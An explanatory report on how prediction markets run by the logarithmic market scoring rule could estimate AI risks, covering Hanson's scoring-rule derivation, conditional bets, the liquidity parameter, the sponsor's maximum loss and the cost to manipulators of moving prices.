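# Prediction markets run by the logarithmic market scoring rule for estimating AI risk, and what it costs to manipulate them

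## Betting on an event and reading the price as a probability

In a prediction market, people bet on whether a stated event will happen, and onlookers read the current price of a bet as an estimate of the event's probability. The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), devised by the economist Robin Hanson, is one way to run such a market. A computer program takes the other side of every bet, and whoever funds the program knows beforehand the most it can lose. This report is about using LMSR markets to estimate risks from artificial intelligence, and what it would cost someone to distort their prices. Researchers have mostly studied the formula, attempts to manipulate other kinds of market, the settling of bets, and AI forecasting separately. LMSR markets for AI risk are largely a proposal, without a long track record to judge them by.

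The AI questions that such a market might cover range from easy to check to nearly uncheckable. Traders could bet on a measured capability, such as whether any AI system will complete at least half the tasks in a named suite of month-long software projects by the end of 2027, according to the laboratory that runs the suite. They could bet on a recorded incident, such as whether a named public register will list, by the same date, a case in which an AI system acting without authorisation cut off a city's electricity. Or they could bet on a catastrophe, such as whether an AI system will cause more than a million deaths before 2040.

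### Shares and prices

People in these markets trade shares, each of which pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. A Yes share on the power-cut question pays $1 if the register lists such a case in time, and a No share pays $1 if it does not. One of each always pays exactly $1 in total, so if Yes sells for 5 cents, No should sell for about 95 cents. If the pair sold for less than $1, anyone could buy both and profit from the difference.

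A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so to someone who puts the chance at p, it is worth p dollars on average. At a price of 5 cents, someone who believes the chance is 8% expects to gain 3 cents on every Yes share. Someone who believes it is 2% expects to gain 3 cents on every No share, which costs 95 cents and is worth 98 cents on average. Purchases of Yes push the Yes price up, and purchases of No push it down. Only a person who puts the chance at exactly 5% expects no gain from buying either. That is why Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, treats the price of a Yes share as a consensus estimate of the event's probability.

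The argument assumes that traders care only about their average winnings. It leaves out their dislike of risk, the interest their money could earn elsewhere, and how much a dollar would be worth to them if the bet paid off. These factors matter little for an election next month but a good deal for an event that is rare, distant or terrible.

Reading prices as probabilities has worked well on ordinary subjects. Hanson cites early evidence that the Iowa Electronic Market, a small academic exchange, came closer to the results of US presidential elections than major opinion polls of the same date in 451 of 596 comparisons, and that internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8. But elections and sales figures recur, and someone always publishes the results. Hanson asks for variables that people can verify afterwards with little controversy.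 A test score meets that condition easily and an entry in a register meets it fairly well, but a catastrophe may leave nobody to collect on the bet.

### Order books and thin markets

The large real-money venues run order books, in which a bet needs a matching offer from another trader. According to the documentation of Polymarket, one of the largest, a new market has no price until two offers match. Suppose one trader offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share. The offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange turns that dollar into one Yes share and one No share and gives each buyer the share he wanted.

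Offers without a match wait in the order book. *The Orderbook*, a help page from Polymarket's main American rival, Kalshi, shows traders bidding 71 cents for 75,000 Yes shares while others ask 74 cents for 5,010. Anyone who wants to trade immediately buys at 74 or sells at 71, and the 3-cent gap is the spread. A bid of 71 cents for Yes is the same as an offer to sell No at 29, so the No side mirrors the Yes side. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask as the probability, or the price of the last trade if the spread is wider than 10 cents.

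A narrow spread requires many traders. Abramowicz, a law professor writing as a guest on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, gave an example from Intrade, an earlier exchange, where the market put Imran Khan's chance of becoming prime minister of Pakistan somewhere between 10% and 90%. That range is too wide to be of much use. The last traded price would not help either, because in a market that nobody visits it may be months old.

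Hanson calls this the thin-market problem. Traders have to choose the same event, out of an astronomical number of possible ones, and turn up at the same time. Hanson's *Issues In Information Market Design* explains why waiting for a match is costly. Suppose an engineer offers to sell Yes shares on the power-cut question at 6 cents and goes to bed. If news breaks overnight of an AI agent loose in a utility's control system, somebody will buy her shares at the old price before she wakes. If the news is reassuring, nobody takes the offer and she gains nothing. This risk grows the longer an offer stands, so traders gather where they expect a quick match and leave the other markets empty.

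His extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it, resembles many AI questions. For example, an evaluator may have spent months watching a model attempt the same tasks. She can post any offer she likes, but no sensible outsider will accept it, so the price never reflects what she knows. An exchange can help a little by matching all offers at fixed hours, or by using software to search for packages of offers that fit together, but neither method provides a counterparty when there is none.

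### Why informed people may refuse to bet with each other

A larger crowd of experts would not necessarily help. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider risk-averse people who have already made every trade that could benefit one of them without hurting another, and who then receive private information. They prove that if these people are rational, and it is common knowledge that everyone who agrees to a trade expects to be better off, they can never agree on any further trade, however widely their information differs.

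Consider a bet between two people who started from the same beliefs but have since seen different evidence. Alice offers to sell a Yes share at 6 cents. Bob's estimate from his own evidence is 10%, so the price looks low to him. But Alice is presumably selling because her evidence led her to an estimate below 6%, so Bob lowers his. Alice, seeing that Bob wants to buy, raises hers. Whatever one of them wins the other loses, so once each has fully accounted for the other's willingness to bet, they cannot both expect to profit, and neither wants the risk of a bet with no expected gain.

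People do bet, and *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) puts Polymarket's 2024 trading volume at about $7 billion. This is consistent with the theorem, because its premises fail in real markets. Some traders are hedging a risk they already carry, some enjoy gambling, and some think they know more than they do. Hanson grants that speculation is surprisingly common and suggests that the cause may be widespread irrationality or a wish to show off expertise, as in bar bets. He doubts that anyone can induce much more of it for new markets without drawing it away from existing ones.

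That doubt seems well founded for a specialised question. An election attracts partisans and overconfident amateurs, and well-informed traders come to win their money. A question about month-long software projects attracts few partisans or amateurs, so an expert who does consider trading will mostly find other experts, whose offers she has the most reason to be wary of.

### The sponsor

The solution is a sponsor, or "patron" in Hanson's term, who funds the market and bears its loss. The sponsor might be a ministry, an insurer, a research institute or anyone else willing to pay for a decent estimate of the probability. Hanson's web page *Idea Futures* describes the subsidy as an "information prize", a reward for those who first provide information on a question. Because the sponsor adds money, the traders' winnings and losses don't have to cancel out. All of them can expect to gain at the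 sponsor's expense, so the no-trade argument no longer applies.

A sponsor can spend the subsidy in several ways. Abramowicz favoured rewarding traders who post aggressive offers to buy and sell, which narrows the spread. A sponsor could also pay people to bet at random, which would attract experts to take the other side but add noise to the price. Hanson prefers to fund an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and shifts its price after each trade. The lone evaluator can then bet against the program at any time. On average, the subsidy goes to people who bring new information. The LMSR is a formula for setting such a program's prices.

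None of the three most discussed venues uses the LMSR. Polymarket and Kalshi match traders through order books. Manifold, which hosts more markets than any other platform, has an automated market maker that uses the constant-product rule. As Rasooly and Rozzi explain it, the market maker holds y Yes shares and n No shares and quotes n/(n + y) as the price of Yes. When a trader spends money on Yes, the market maker converts the money into equal numbers of Yes and No shares, adds them to its holdings, and gives the trader enough Yes shares to return the product y × n to its previous value. From 100 shares of each kind and a price of 0.50, a purchase of 10 currency units yields about 19 Yes shares and moves the price to about 0.55. How these venues have coped with manipulation is therefore evidence about related mechanisms, and how far it applies to an LMSR market depends on how similar the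 traders, stakes and pricing are.

### What a manipulator can attack

When a market informs decisions, people have a reason to manipulate it. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) classifies the ways of doing this by what the manipulator changes.

Price manipulation is trading to make the price differ from what the trader believes, for a benefit outside the market or a later profit in it. For example, an AI company might buy No shares on a catastrophe question in the week before legislators vote on a safety law. Outcome manipulation is causing or preventing the event itself. For example, a holder of Yes shares on the power-cut question might set the AI agent loose. Record manipulation is corrupting the evidence or the decision that settles a bet, such as by bribing the keeper of the register to list a case that never happened.

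People can attack the record because the event does not trigger payment by itself. Someone must decide which outcome occurred (the resolution) before money changes hands (the settlement). *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) shows in detail that these stages are distinct on Polymarket. Informed trading is separate from attacks on the event or the record. A person who profits from knowing more, without interfering with either, is doing what the sponsor pays for, although he may be breaking the law or a duty to his employer.

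The distinction matters in practice because defending one target can leave another exposed. In Nechepurenko's example, a robust price index makes it more expensive to distort the price briefly but does nothing to discourage bribing a participant in the event.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The closest thing to a forerunner was the Policy Analysis Market, which never opened. The firm Net Exchange built it for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and Hanson helped design it. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, traders were to forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern nations for each quarter, and to bet on combinations of these, such as the effect of an American troop withdrawal on a country's stability.

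The project had trouble with thin trading early on. In a first trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades. In later laboratory tests, where six traders had to set 255 prices in five minutes, an automated market maker designed by Hanson was the most accurate mechanism. Polk, Hanson and colleagues, in *The Policy Analysis Market*, expected a thin market even with the planned 10,000 traders, so they made the market maker the only way to trade. Its $50,000 subsidy kept individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

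On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the programme, whose website had shown the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as sample bets. Wyden asked reporters why terrorists would not join in, either to mislead the American authorities about their plans or to earn money for al-Qaeda. He explained that a contract on a prime minister's death, bought for 5 cents, would pay a dollar if the prime minister died, a profit of 95 cents (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). Dorgan told the Senate the same day that the programme was "offensive" and of no value to anyone (Dorgan, *DARPA and the Futures Market*, 2003). The secretary of defense cancelled it the next morning.

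In his question, Wyden conflated price manipulation (betting to mislead) with profiting from an attack that the bettor is planning. The worry about profit looks overblown. Bets of a few tens of dollars would raise little money for terrorism, and Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market would not have allowed bets on where or when an attack would happen. The worry about misleading prices is harder to dismiss. In *Terrorism*, a newspaper article published two days after the cancellation, the Nobel-winning economist Stiglitz (2003) argued that anonymous traders could manipulate a market with few participants and create a false sense of security or alarm. He thought removing anonymity would not help, because people who knew something about terrorism would then be reluctant to trade on it.

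Hanson's team took price manipulation seriously enough to run experiments on it from the start. But a subsidy too small to enrich a terrorist also makes the price cheap to move. How much it costs to move depends on the formula the market maker uses to set prices.

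## How the logarithmic market scoring rule sets prices

The formula comes from a method for paying a single forecaster. Suppose a research institute wants to know how likely it is that a named public record will show, by a set date, an AI incident that did at least $1 billion of damage. This question will be the example from here on. The institute asks one expert for a probability and promises her a payment that depends on her answer and the outcome. It needs a payment rule under which she expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she believes.

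The obvious payment rule gives her a reason to misreport her belief. Suppose the institute pays her $10,000 times the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes the chance of an incident is 10% and reports 10%, she expects 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $9,000, or $8,200. If she reports zero, she expects 0.9 × $10,000, or $9,000. She therefore reports zero, and the institute learns only that she thinks the incident is less likely than not.

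### Paying one forecaster honestly

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster maximises her expected reward by reporting what she believes. Hanson traces the first such rule, which was quadratic, to Brier in 1950, and the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952. The logarithmic rule pays b·ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm, and b is a positive number of dollars that sets the size of the stakes.

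If she believes the chance is p and reports r, her expected reward is

b × [p·ln(r) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − r)].

Raising r increases the first term at the rate p/r and reduces the second at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − r). The two rates are equal only when r = p. At any other r, she gains by moving her report toward p, so her best report is p, the probability she actually believes.

The same holds for any number of outcomes. If she believes the probabilities p_i and reports r_i, misreporting lowers her expected profit by b·Σ p_i·ln(p_i/r_i). Because ln(x) never exceeds x − 1, the sum can't be negative, and it is zero only when every r_i equals p_i. The sum is called the relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

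The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an expert could never make money under this rule alone. With b = $10,000, an expert who reported 10% would owe the institute $23,026 if the incident happened and $1,054 if it didn't, and nobody would agree to that. The institute can fix this by adding a payment that doesn't depend on her report, since that leaves her best report the same. A convenient choice is to pay her for improving on a reference report. If the institute's own guess is 5%, it pays her b·ln(r/0.05) if the record shows the incident and b·ln((1 − r)/0.95) if it does not.

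Now an expert who repeats the institute's 5% gets nothing, whether or not the incident occurs. One who reports 10% receives $6,931 if it occurs and pays $541 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 10%, she expects to gain about $207 by reporting 10% and to lose about $160 by reporting 20%.

Under the logarithmic rule, as a report approaches zero, the penalty if the event happens anyway grows towards infinity, so the rule can't accept a report of exactly zero. The payment depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, not on how they spread the rest among the other outcomes. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, credits Savage with showing that no other proper rule has this property. (With only two outcomes the property is trivial, because one probability fixes the other.) This property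 is why the logarithmic rule handles conditional bets better than its rivals do.

### Letting anyone replace the report

The institute could pay several experts separately, but that would multiply the cost and produce different estimates that are hard to combine by formula. Hanson lists three conditions that a reasonable formula might meet. If every expert thinks two events are independent, the combined estimate should treat them as independent too. The result should be the same whether the experts take in new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. It should also be the same whether a variable is dropped before or after combining. Any formula that meets any two of these conditions must adopt one expert's opinion and ignore the rest.

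Hanson's solution was to have the experts share one scoring rule in turn. There is always a current report, which starts as the sponsor's own estimate. Anyone may replace it at any time. The newcomer will receive the score of his own report once the outcome is known, and in exchange he takes over the duty to pay the score of the report he replaced. If he changes the probabilities from p to p′ and outcome i occurs, he ends up with

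b·ln(p′_i) − b·ln(p_i) = b·ln(p′_i/p_i).

This is the expert's payment from before, except that the previous person's report replaces the institute's 5%. The newcomer can't alter the previous report, so he maximises his expected profit by maximising his own expected score, which he does by reporting what he believes. This assumes he cares only about the profit on this trade. Someone who plans to trade again, or who wants the price to be wrong, may behave differently.

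Suppose three people trade on the billion-dollar question, with b = $10,000 and an opening report of 5%. The table gives each trader's gain or loss to the nearest dollar.

| Trader | Change in the report | If the record shows the incident | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance analyst | 5% to 10% | +$6,931 | −$541 |
| Sceptic | 10% to 4% | −$9,163 | +$645 |
| Model evaluator | 4% to 8% | +$6,931 | −$426 |
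| All three together | 5% to 8% | +$4,700 | −$321 |

The last row is what a single person would have received for moving the report straight from 5% to 8%. Each intermediate report appears twice in the total, once as a score to be received and once as a score to be paid, so it cancels. In symbols, after T reports on which outcome i occurs, the payments add up to

[s_i(1) − s_i(0)] + [s_i(2) − s_i(1)] + … + [s_i(T) − s_i(T − 1)] = s_i(T) − s_i(0),

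where s_i(t) is the score of report number t. The sponsor therefore owes the last score minus the first, however many people trade in between, and this is why it can work out its largest possible loss beforehand. In the example, the sponsor pays out $4,700 if the incident occurs and collects $321 if it does not. If 8% is the right probability, it expects to pay about $81 for having learned it.

Under Hanson's rule, a trader's report takes effect only after he deposits the most he could lose on it, which ensures that losers pay. The analyst deposits $541 and the sceptic $9,163.

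With a single participant, this works as an ordinary scoring rule, so a lone evaluator with private knowledge can still be paid for it. It works like a betting market when many people take part, because anyone who raises one probability and lowers another gains if the first outcome happens and loses if the second does. Hanson calls the general method a market scoring rule, and the LMSR is the version that uses the logarithmic score.

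### The same rule as a seller of shares

Most people would rather buy shares than report probabilities. The two are equivalent, and *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) shows how to convert one into the other.

Let q_i be the number of shares of outcome i that the market maker has sold, net of any it has bought back. Let C(q) be the cost function, a formula whose change between two market states is the price of the trade between them. A trader who moves the share counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). If outcome i occurs, he collects $1 on each of his q′_i − q_i shares, so his profit is

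[q′_i − C(q′)] − [q_i − C(q)].

Under the scoring rule his profit was b·ln(p′_i) − b·ln(p_i). The two profits agree for every trade and every outcome if, at all times,

b·ln(p_i) = q_i − C(q), which is the same as p_i = exp((q_i − C(q))/b).

The probabilities have to add up to 1. Adding the right-hand side over all outcomes and setting the total equal to 1 gives exp(C(q)/b) = Σ exp(q_j/b), and taking logarithms gives the cost function of the LMSR:

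C(q) = b·ln(Σ exp(q_j/b)).

Putting this back into the expression for p_i gives the price:

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b).

This p_i is both the current probability report and the price, in dollars per share, of the next tiny fraction of a share of outcome i. It is the derivative of C with respect to q_i. Every price is positive, and the prices sum to 1 because the numerators add up to the denominator.

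A complete set of shares, one of each outcome, always costs $1. Buying k complete sets multiplies every exponential in the cost function C by exp(k/b), so C rises by k. Chen and Vaughan (2010) prove in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that a differentiable cost function has this property if and only if its prices always sum to 1.

### The billion-dollar question in shares

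If the market maker has sold equal numbers of Yes and No shares, each share costs 50 cents. To open at 5%, the sponsor adds 29,444 No shares to the count before trading begins. This number is b·ln(19), since 5% means odds of 19 to 1 against. Nobody owns these shares, so the sponsor never pays out on them.

Suppose a trader believes the chance is 10%, which makes a Yes share worth 10 cents to him. The price is 5 cents, so he buys. Each purchase raises the price slightly, and he stops when it reaches 10 cents. By then he has bought about 7,472 shares. The cost function has risen from $29,957 to $30,498, so he pays the difference of $541, an average of about 7.2 cents a share.

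If the record shows the incident, his shares pay $7,472 and he is $6,931 ahead. If it doesn't, he loses his $541. By his own estimate, his expected gain is 0.1 × $6,931 − 0.9 × $541, or about $207. These are the same figures the scoring rule gave, with the purchase price in place of the deposit, and he no longer needs to know about the logarithm.

A sceptic who puts the chance at 1% would buy No shares from the same starting point. She would need about 16,507 of them, costing $16,094, to bring the price of Yes down from 5% to 1%. She would make $412 if the incident didn't occur and lose all $16,094 if it did. By her own estimate, her expected profit is about $247, slightly more than the first trader expects from his bet, but she has to put up about thirty times as much money. Betting against an unlikely event also requires a large stake for a small possible profit in other kinds of market.

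*Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) compares the two forms of payment in a teaching example about a hurricane in Florida, with b = $1 and an opening price of 50%. The first trader buys one Yes share for 62 cents, which moves the price to 73%. If the hurricane comes, he collects $1 and gains 38 cents, the same amount the scoring rule would pay him, since ln(0.73/0.50) is 0.38. In a market with b = $10,000, moving the price from 50% to 73% would take 10,000 shares and cost about $6,200.

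Hanson argues that the price should rise when people buy because buyers tend to know something, so a purchase is evidence that the price was too low. Chen and Pennock give a second explanation. They prove that the LMSR quotes the same prices as a risk-averse gambler whose dislike of risk does not depend on his wealth and who accepts tiny bets that leave his expected utility unchanged. After selling 7,472 Yes shares for $541, such a gambler stands to lose $6,931 if the incident occurs. A dollar in that event is now worth more to him, so he charges more for further promises to pay one. If he still believes the incident has a 5% chance of occurring, the price at which he is indifferent to another tiny bet is exactly 10 cents.

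### Why the route makes no difference

The cost function depends only on how many shares of each kind are outstanding, not on who bought them or in what order. A trade therefore costs the same however the trader carries it out. If the buyer who wants to reach 10% first stops at 7%, he pays $213 for 3,577 shares. If nobody else trades in the meantime, the remaining 3,895 shares cost him $328, for the same total of $541. He saves nothing by splitting the purchase across many small orders or accounts.

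Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, describe the cost of a trade as the integral of the prices along any path between the share counts before and after it. Every path gives the same cost, a property called path independence. With several outcomes, a trader therefore pays the same total for a given set of shares whether they buy the first outcome and then the second, buy them in the reverse order, or alternate between them.

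It follows that a round trip costs nothing. Someone who buys 7,472 shares and sells them back before anyone else trades recovers all $541. A manipulator therefore loses money on average from holding a mispriced position or from others trading against it, not from trading itself. Path independence also protects the sponsor. Without it, a loop of trades could return the market maker to its starting state with less money, and a trader who found the loop could repeat it until the sponsor's money was gone.

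### Other scoring rules make other markets

Any proper scoring rule can be extended from one forecaster to many, and most have an equivalent market maker that sells shares. Chen and Vaughan prove a one-to-one match between broad classes of proper scoring rules and cost functions. A scoring rule and its matching cost function give the same profit in each outcome for the same change of prices, as long as all prices stay above zero. *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (2023) gives the general construction, in which the cost function is the convex conjugate of an honest forecaster's expected score. For the logarithmic rule, C(q) is the largest value of Σ p_i·q_i − b·Σ p_i·ln(p_i) over all probability distributions p, and the market maker quotes the maximizing distribution as its prices.

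Manifold's constant-product rule also belongs to this family. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023) shows that the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, which uses the same rule, is equivalent to a prediction market run on a proper scoring rule. Wang and Yu write the score as −k·√((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred and k is the square root of the product that the rule holds constant. In the earlier example of a pool with 100 shares of each kind, k is 100. If the answer is Yes, the trader who spent 10 currency units on about 19.1 Yes shares gains 9.1 units, which equals the change in the score.

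So a trader who considers only the current trade has the same reason to be honest on Manifold as in an LMSR market. The two markets differ in how much money it takes to move the price at different probabilities, and in what happens when people bet on one event given another.

### Bets on one event given another

A policymaker may care less about the overall chance of a billion-dollar incident than about how that chance depends on some decision. Suppose the institute also wants to know whether a particular company will publish the weights of its next model (the numbers that anyone would need to run it on their own computers). A combined market has four outcomes: both the incident and the publication happen, only the publication happens, only the incident happens, or neither happens. The market maker sells shares in each outcome and prices all four with the same formula. The price of the incident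 is the sum of the prices of the two outcomes in which it happens.

Suppose the market opens with a 40% chance that the company publishes and a 5% chance of an incident whether or not it does. The second column below shows the resulting opening prices.

| Outcome | Opening price | After the bet, logarithmic rule | After the bet, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and incident | 2.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
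| Publication, no incident | 38.0% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| Incident, no publication | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Neither | 57.0% | 57.0% | 56.4% |
| *Chance of publication* | *40.0%* | *40.0%* | *41.3%* |

A security researcher believes that if the company publishes the weights (B), the chance of an incident (A) is 10%. She has no opinion on whether it will publish. She wants a bet that pays if an incident follows publication, costs her money if none does, and is void if the company doesn't publish. Hanson builds this bet by having her exchange shares that pay $1 if B happens for shares that pay $1 if A and B both happen. Both kinds are worthless without B, so she takes no risk on whether B happens.

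In the LMSR market with b = $10,000, she gives up 541 of the first and receives 7,472 of the second. She gains $6,931 if both events happen, loses $541 if only the publication does, and breaks even if the company does not publish. These are the stakes of an ordinary bet that moves the probability from 5% to 10%, with a refund if the condition fails. Her bet raises the chance of an incident given publication to 10%, and the overall chance of an incident from 5% to 7%. The chance of publication stays at 40%, as it should, because she has offered no information about it.

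This follows from the earlier formula, p_i = exp((q_i − C(q))/b). Her trade doesn't change the share counts for the two outcomes without publication, and because she swaps claims for claims without paying cash, it doesn't change C(q) either. So the prices of those two outcomes stay the same, and so does the chance of publication.

Under the quadratic rule, a bet built in the same way to bring the conditional chance to 10% also raises the chance of publication to 41.3% and lowers the chance of an incident without publication from 5% to about 4%. The researcher had no view on either. Someone who knew the company's plans could profit by pushing the price back, but until then the new prices would not reflect anyone's opinion.

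Hanson's first theorem is that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged. For any third event C, the bet also preserves the chance of C in each of three cases: when A and B both happen, when B happens without A, and when B does not happen. In his weather example, a bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday does not change the chance of rain on Monday. If current prices make Wednesday's rain independent of Monday's once Tuesday's is known, the bet preserves that independence too. People can therefore each work on the part of a problem they understand without undoing others' work on other parts.

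The second theorem is the converse. Whenever there are at least three outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule under which a bet on A given B always leaves the probability of B unchanged. Hanson derives this from the way prices respond to trades, but a shorter proof uses the property he credits to Savage. A bet between outcomes 1 and 2 that is void if outcome 3 occurs must change neither the probability of outcome 3 nor the trader's payoff there. So the score for outcome 3 must be a function f of that outcome's probability alone, however the remaining probability is divided between 1 and 2. By the same argument, each outcome has such a function. For honesty to be optimal, p_i·f′(p_i) must be equal for all outcomes, whatever their probabilities, and with three or more outcomes this is possible only if p_i·f′(p_i) is constant. The slope of f is then a constant divided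 by p, so f is a constant times ln(p), plus another constant, which is the logarithmic rule.

A difference between conditional prices does not necessarily show cause and effect. If the incident is priced at 10% with publication and 5% without, the gap may arise because publication is dangerous, or because the company would publish only if its rivals were already being reckless.

Computation also limits these markets, because each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible outcomes, and thirty questions make more than a billion. Hanson thought exact prices were practical for a dozen or so variables with a few values each, but not for around thirty yes-or-no questions on the computers of 2003. Faster computers help only slightly against this doubling. Chen and colleagues proved that exact LMSR prices can be extremely hard to compute even when the market allows only simple bets,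 such as that a given horse will finish in a given place. Approximate prices are risky, because a trader who finds a pattern in the errors can bet against the market maker repeatedly. Some kinds of bet are easier to price. Wang and Yu describe methods for bets on ranges, such as whether the first billion-dollar incident will fall between two dates, in which the work per trade grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible dates. A computer can easily calculate exact prices for a market with a few linked AI questions, or with one question about a date or an amount of damage.

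## The liquidity parameter and the sponsor's largest possible loss

The liquidity parameter b sets the size of every payment in an LMSR market. If the sponsor doubles b, a trader has to buy twice as many shares, at twice the total cost, to move the price by the same amount. The most the sponsor can lose also doubles, so the sponsor is largely choosing a budget when it chooses b.

### Why the loss has a ceiling

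Suppose a market opens with equal prices on n outcomes and no shares sold, so that the cost function starts at C(0) = b·ln(n). When trading ends, traders hold q_i shares of each outcome i, and together they have paid C(q) − b·ln(n). If outcome i occurs, the market maker pays them q_i dollars, so the sponsor loses

q_i − C(q) + b·ln(n).

C(q) is b times the logarithm of a sum of positive terms, one of which is exp(q_i/b). The sum is larger than that term, so C(q) is larger than q_i, and the loss is less than b·ln(n). This bound holds regardless of how many people trade, in what order, or how much they know.

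*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines and shows that the limit cannot be tightened. If traders keep buying only the winning outcome, the loss approaches b·ln(n). A trading fee can only reduce the loss.

With b = $10,000, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931 on a yes-or-no question, $23,026 on a question with ten outcomes, and $58,999 on a question about which day of the year something will happen. Going from 2 outcomes to 365 multiplies the reserve needed to cover that loss by about 8.5. *Who Aggregates Information?* compares this with an exchange that runs a separate order book for each outcome and doesn't offset obligations across books. On that exchange, collateral grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, so the same change would multiply it by more than 180.

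Agrawal, Delage and colleagues (2009) derive the largest possible loss for a broad family of automated market makers in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*, and they find one design whose loss, unlike the logarithmic rule's, has no limit. They also describe a market maker designed only to make its worst result as good as possible. It can't lose anything, but it would accept very few orders, and the sponsor would learn little from them. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the possible loss as what the sponsor is willing to pay to learn that its opening guess was far off.

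### Opening at a low price

For a rare event, the sponsor would open the market below 50%. If outcome i occurs, and its price opened at p_i and ended at p′_i, the sponsor owes b·ln(p′_i/p_i). The final price can't exceed 1, so the loss is at most b·ln(1/p_i).

The sponsor can then weight these ceilings by its own probabilities. If it opens at the prices it believes, its expected loss is at most

b·Σ p_i·ln(1/p_i).

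The sum is the entropy of the sponsor's beliefs, which measures how uncertain the sponsor is. It is largest when all outcomes seem equally likely and falls to zero as one of them becomes certain. The table shows the ceilings for the billion-dollar question with b = $10,000.

| Opening chance of an incident | Most the sponsor can lose if it happens | Most it can lose if it doesn't | Most it can expect to lose |
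|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6,931 | $6,931 | $6,931 |
| 20% | $16,094 | $2,231 | $5,004 |
| 5% | $29,957 | $513 | $1,985 |
| 1% | $46,052 | $101 | $560 |
| 0.1% | $69,078 | $10 | $79 |

A market on a rare risk is cheap on average because the event usually doesn't happen, and then traders could only have moved the price of No from 95 cents to a dollar. If the event happens, traders may have bought thousands of Yes shares for a few cents each, and the sponsor must redeem them for a dollar each. At a starting price of 5 cents for Yes, the sponsor must be able to pay $29,957, even though it expects to lose less than $2,000.

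The sponsor is in effect selling cheap insurance against the event. This is not a serious problem for a research institute that has set the money aside. But an AI company or an insurer would owe traders money at about the same time as it faced lawsuits and claims from the incident itself. If it had not set the money aside, it would be least able to pay traders when it owed them.

Hanson points out that the sponsor minimises its expected payments by opening the market at the probability it believes. A sponsor that believes the probability is 5% but opens at 50% would lose at most $6,931 whether or not the event happened, but the first trader could move the price to 5% and expect to make $4,946 without telling the sponsor anything new. A sponsor facing a rare risk therefore can't minimise both its largest possible loss and its expected payments.

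The sponsor's expected payment is proportional to how much uncertainty the traders remove. It is usually well below the entropy of the opening price, because traders seldom become certain before the outcome is known. Suppose the sponsor opens the market at 5% and expects a 25% chance that traders will discover a warning sign that raises the probability to 17%, and a 75% chance that they will discover reassuring evidence that lowers it to 1%. The entropy of the opening price is worth $1,985, and the average entropy of the two possible final prices, weighted by their chances, is worth $1,560. The sponsor expects to pay the difference, $425.

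Hanson also shows that adding combinations of questions need not add to this cost. At b = $10,000, separate markets on the incident, at 5%, and on whether the company will publish its model weights, at 40%, have expected losses of at most $1,985 and $6,730. If the sponsor initially treats the two events as independent, a single market covering all four outcomes has an expected loss of at most $8,715, the sum of the two. The limit is lower if the sponsor thinks the events are related. In both cases, people can also bet on whether the incident will happen if the weights are published, and the sponsor pays nothing extra except for computing.

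### How far a trade moves the price

*ParlayMarket* (2026) derives the effect of a small order by differentiating the LMSR price. Buying x shares of Yes when the price is p raises the price by about x·p·(1 − p)/b. With b = $10,000, buying a thousand shares raises the price by about 2.5 percentage points when it is at 50%, but by less than half a point when it is at 5%.

Yes and No purchases move the price by different amounts if we count dollars instead of shares. At 5%, $100 buys about 2,000 Yes shares and raises the price by almost a full percentage point, while $100 spent on No buys only about 105 shares and lowers it by a twentieth of a point. At that price, a manipulator's dollar can therefore push the estimate up about nineteen times as far as it can push it down.

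*Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (Shabashev, 2025) gives the need for a single b as one reason the LMSR suits consumer platforms poorly. If b is too small, tiny trades make the price jump. If it is too large, the price barely moves and the operator underwrites a large subsidy. A platform where users create thousands of markets can't easily find one value that works for all of them. But a sponsor with a handful of AI questions can set b separately for each.

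A sponsor with a fixed reserve can start from the largest loss it can bear. If it can pay $100,000 and opens at 5%, it can afford b = $33,381; if it opens at 1%, it can afford only $21,715. It should also check whether the reward is enough to make anyone do research. The $207 that a trader expects from correcting 5% to 10% at b = $10,000 would hardly pay for a morning's work. To raise that to $5,000, the sponsor would need b of about $242,000. Its expected loss would then be at most $48,000, which is modest for a research budget, but it would need a reserve of about $725,000. (A larger b also has a drawback for accuracy, since traders with little money can then correct only small errors.)

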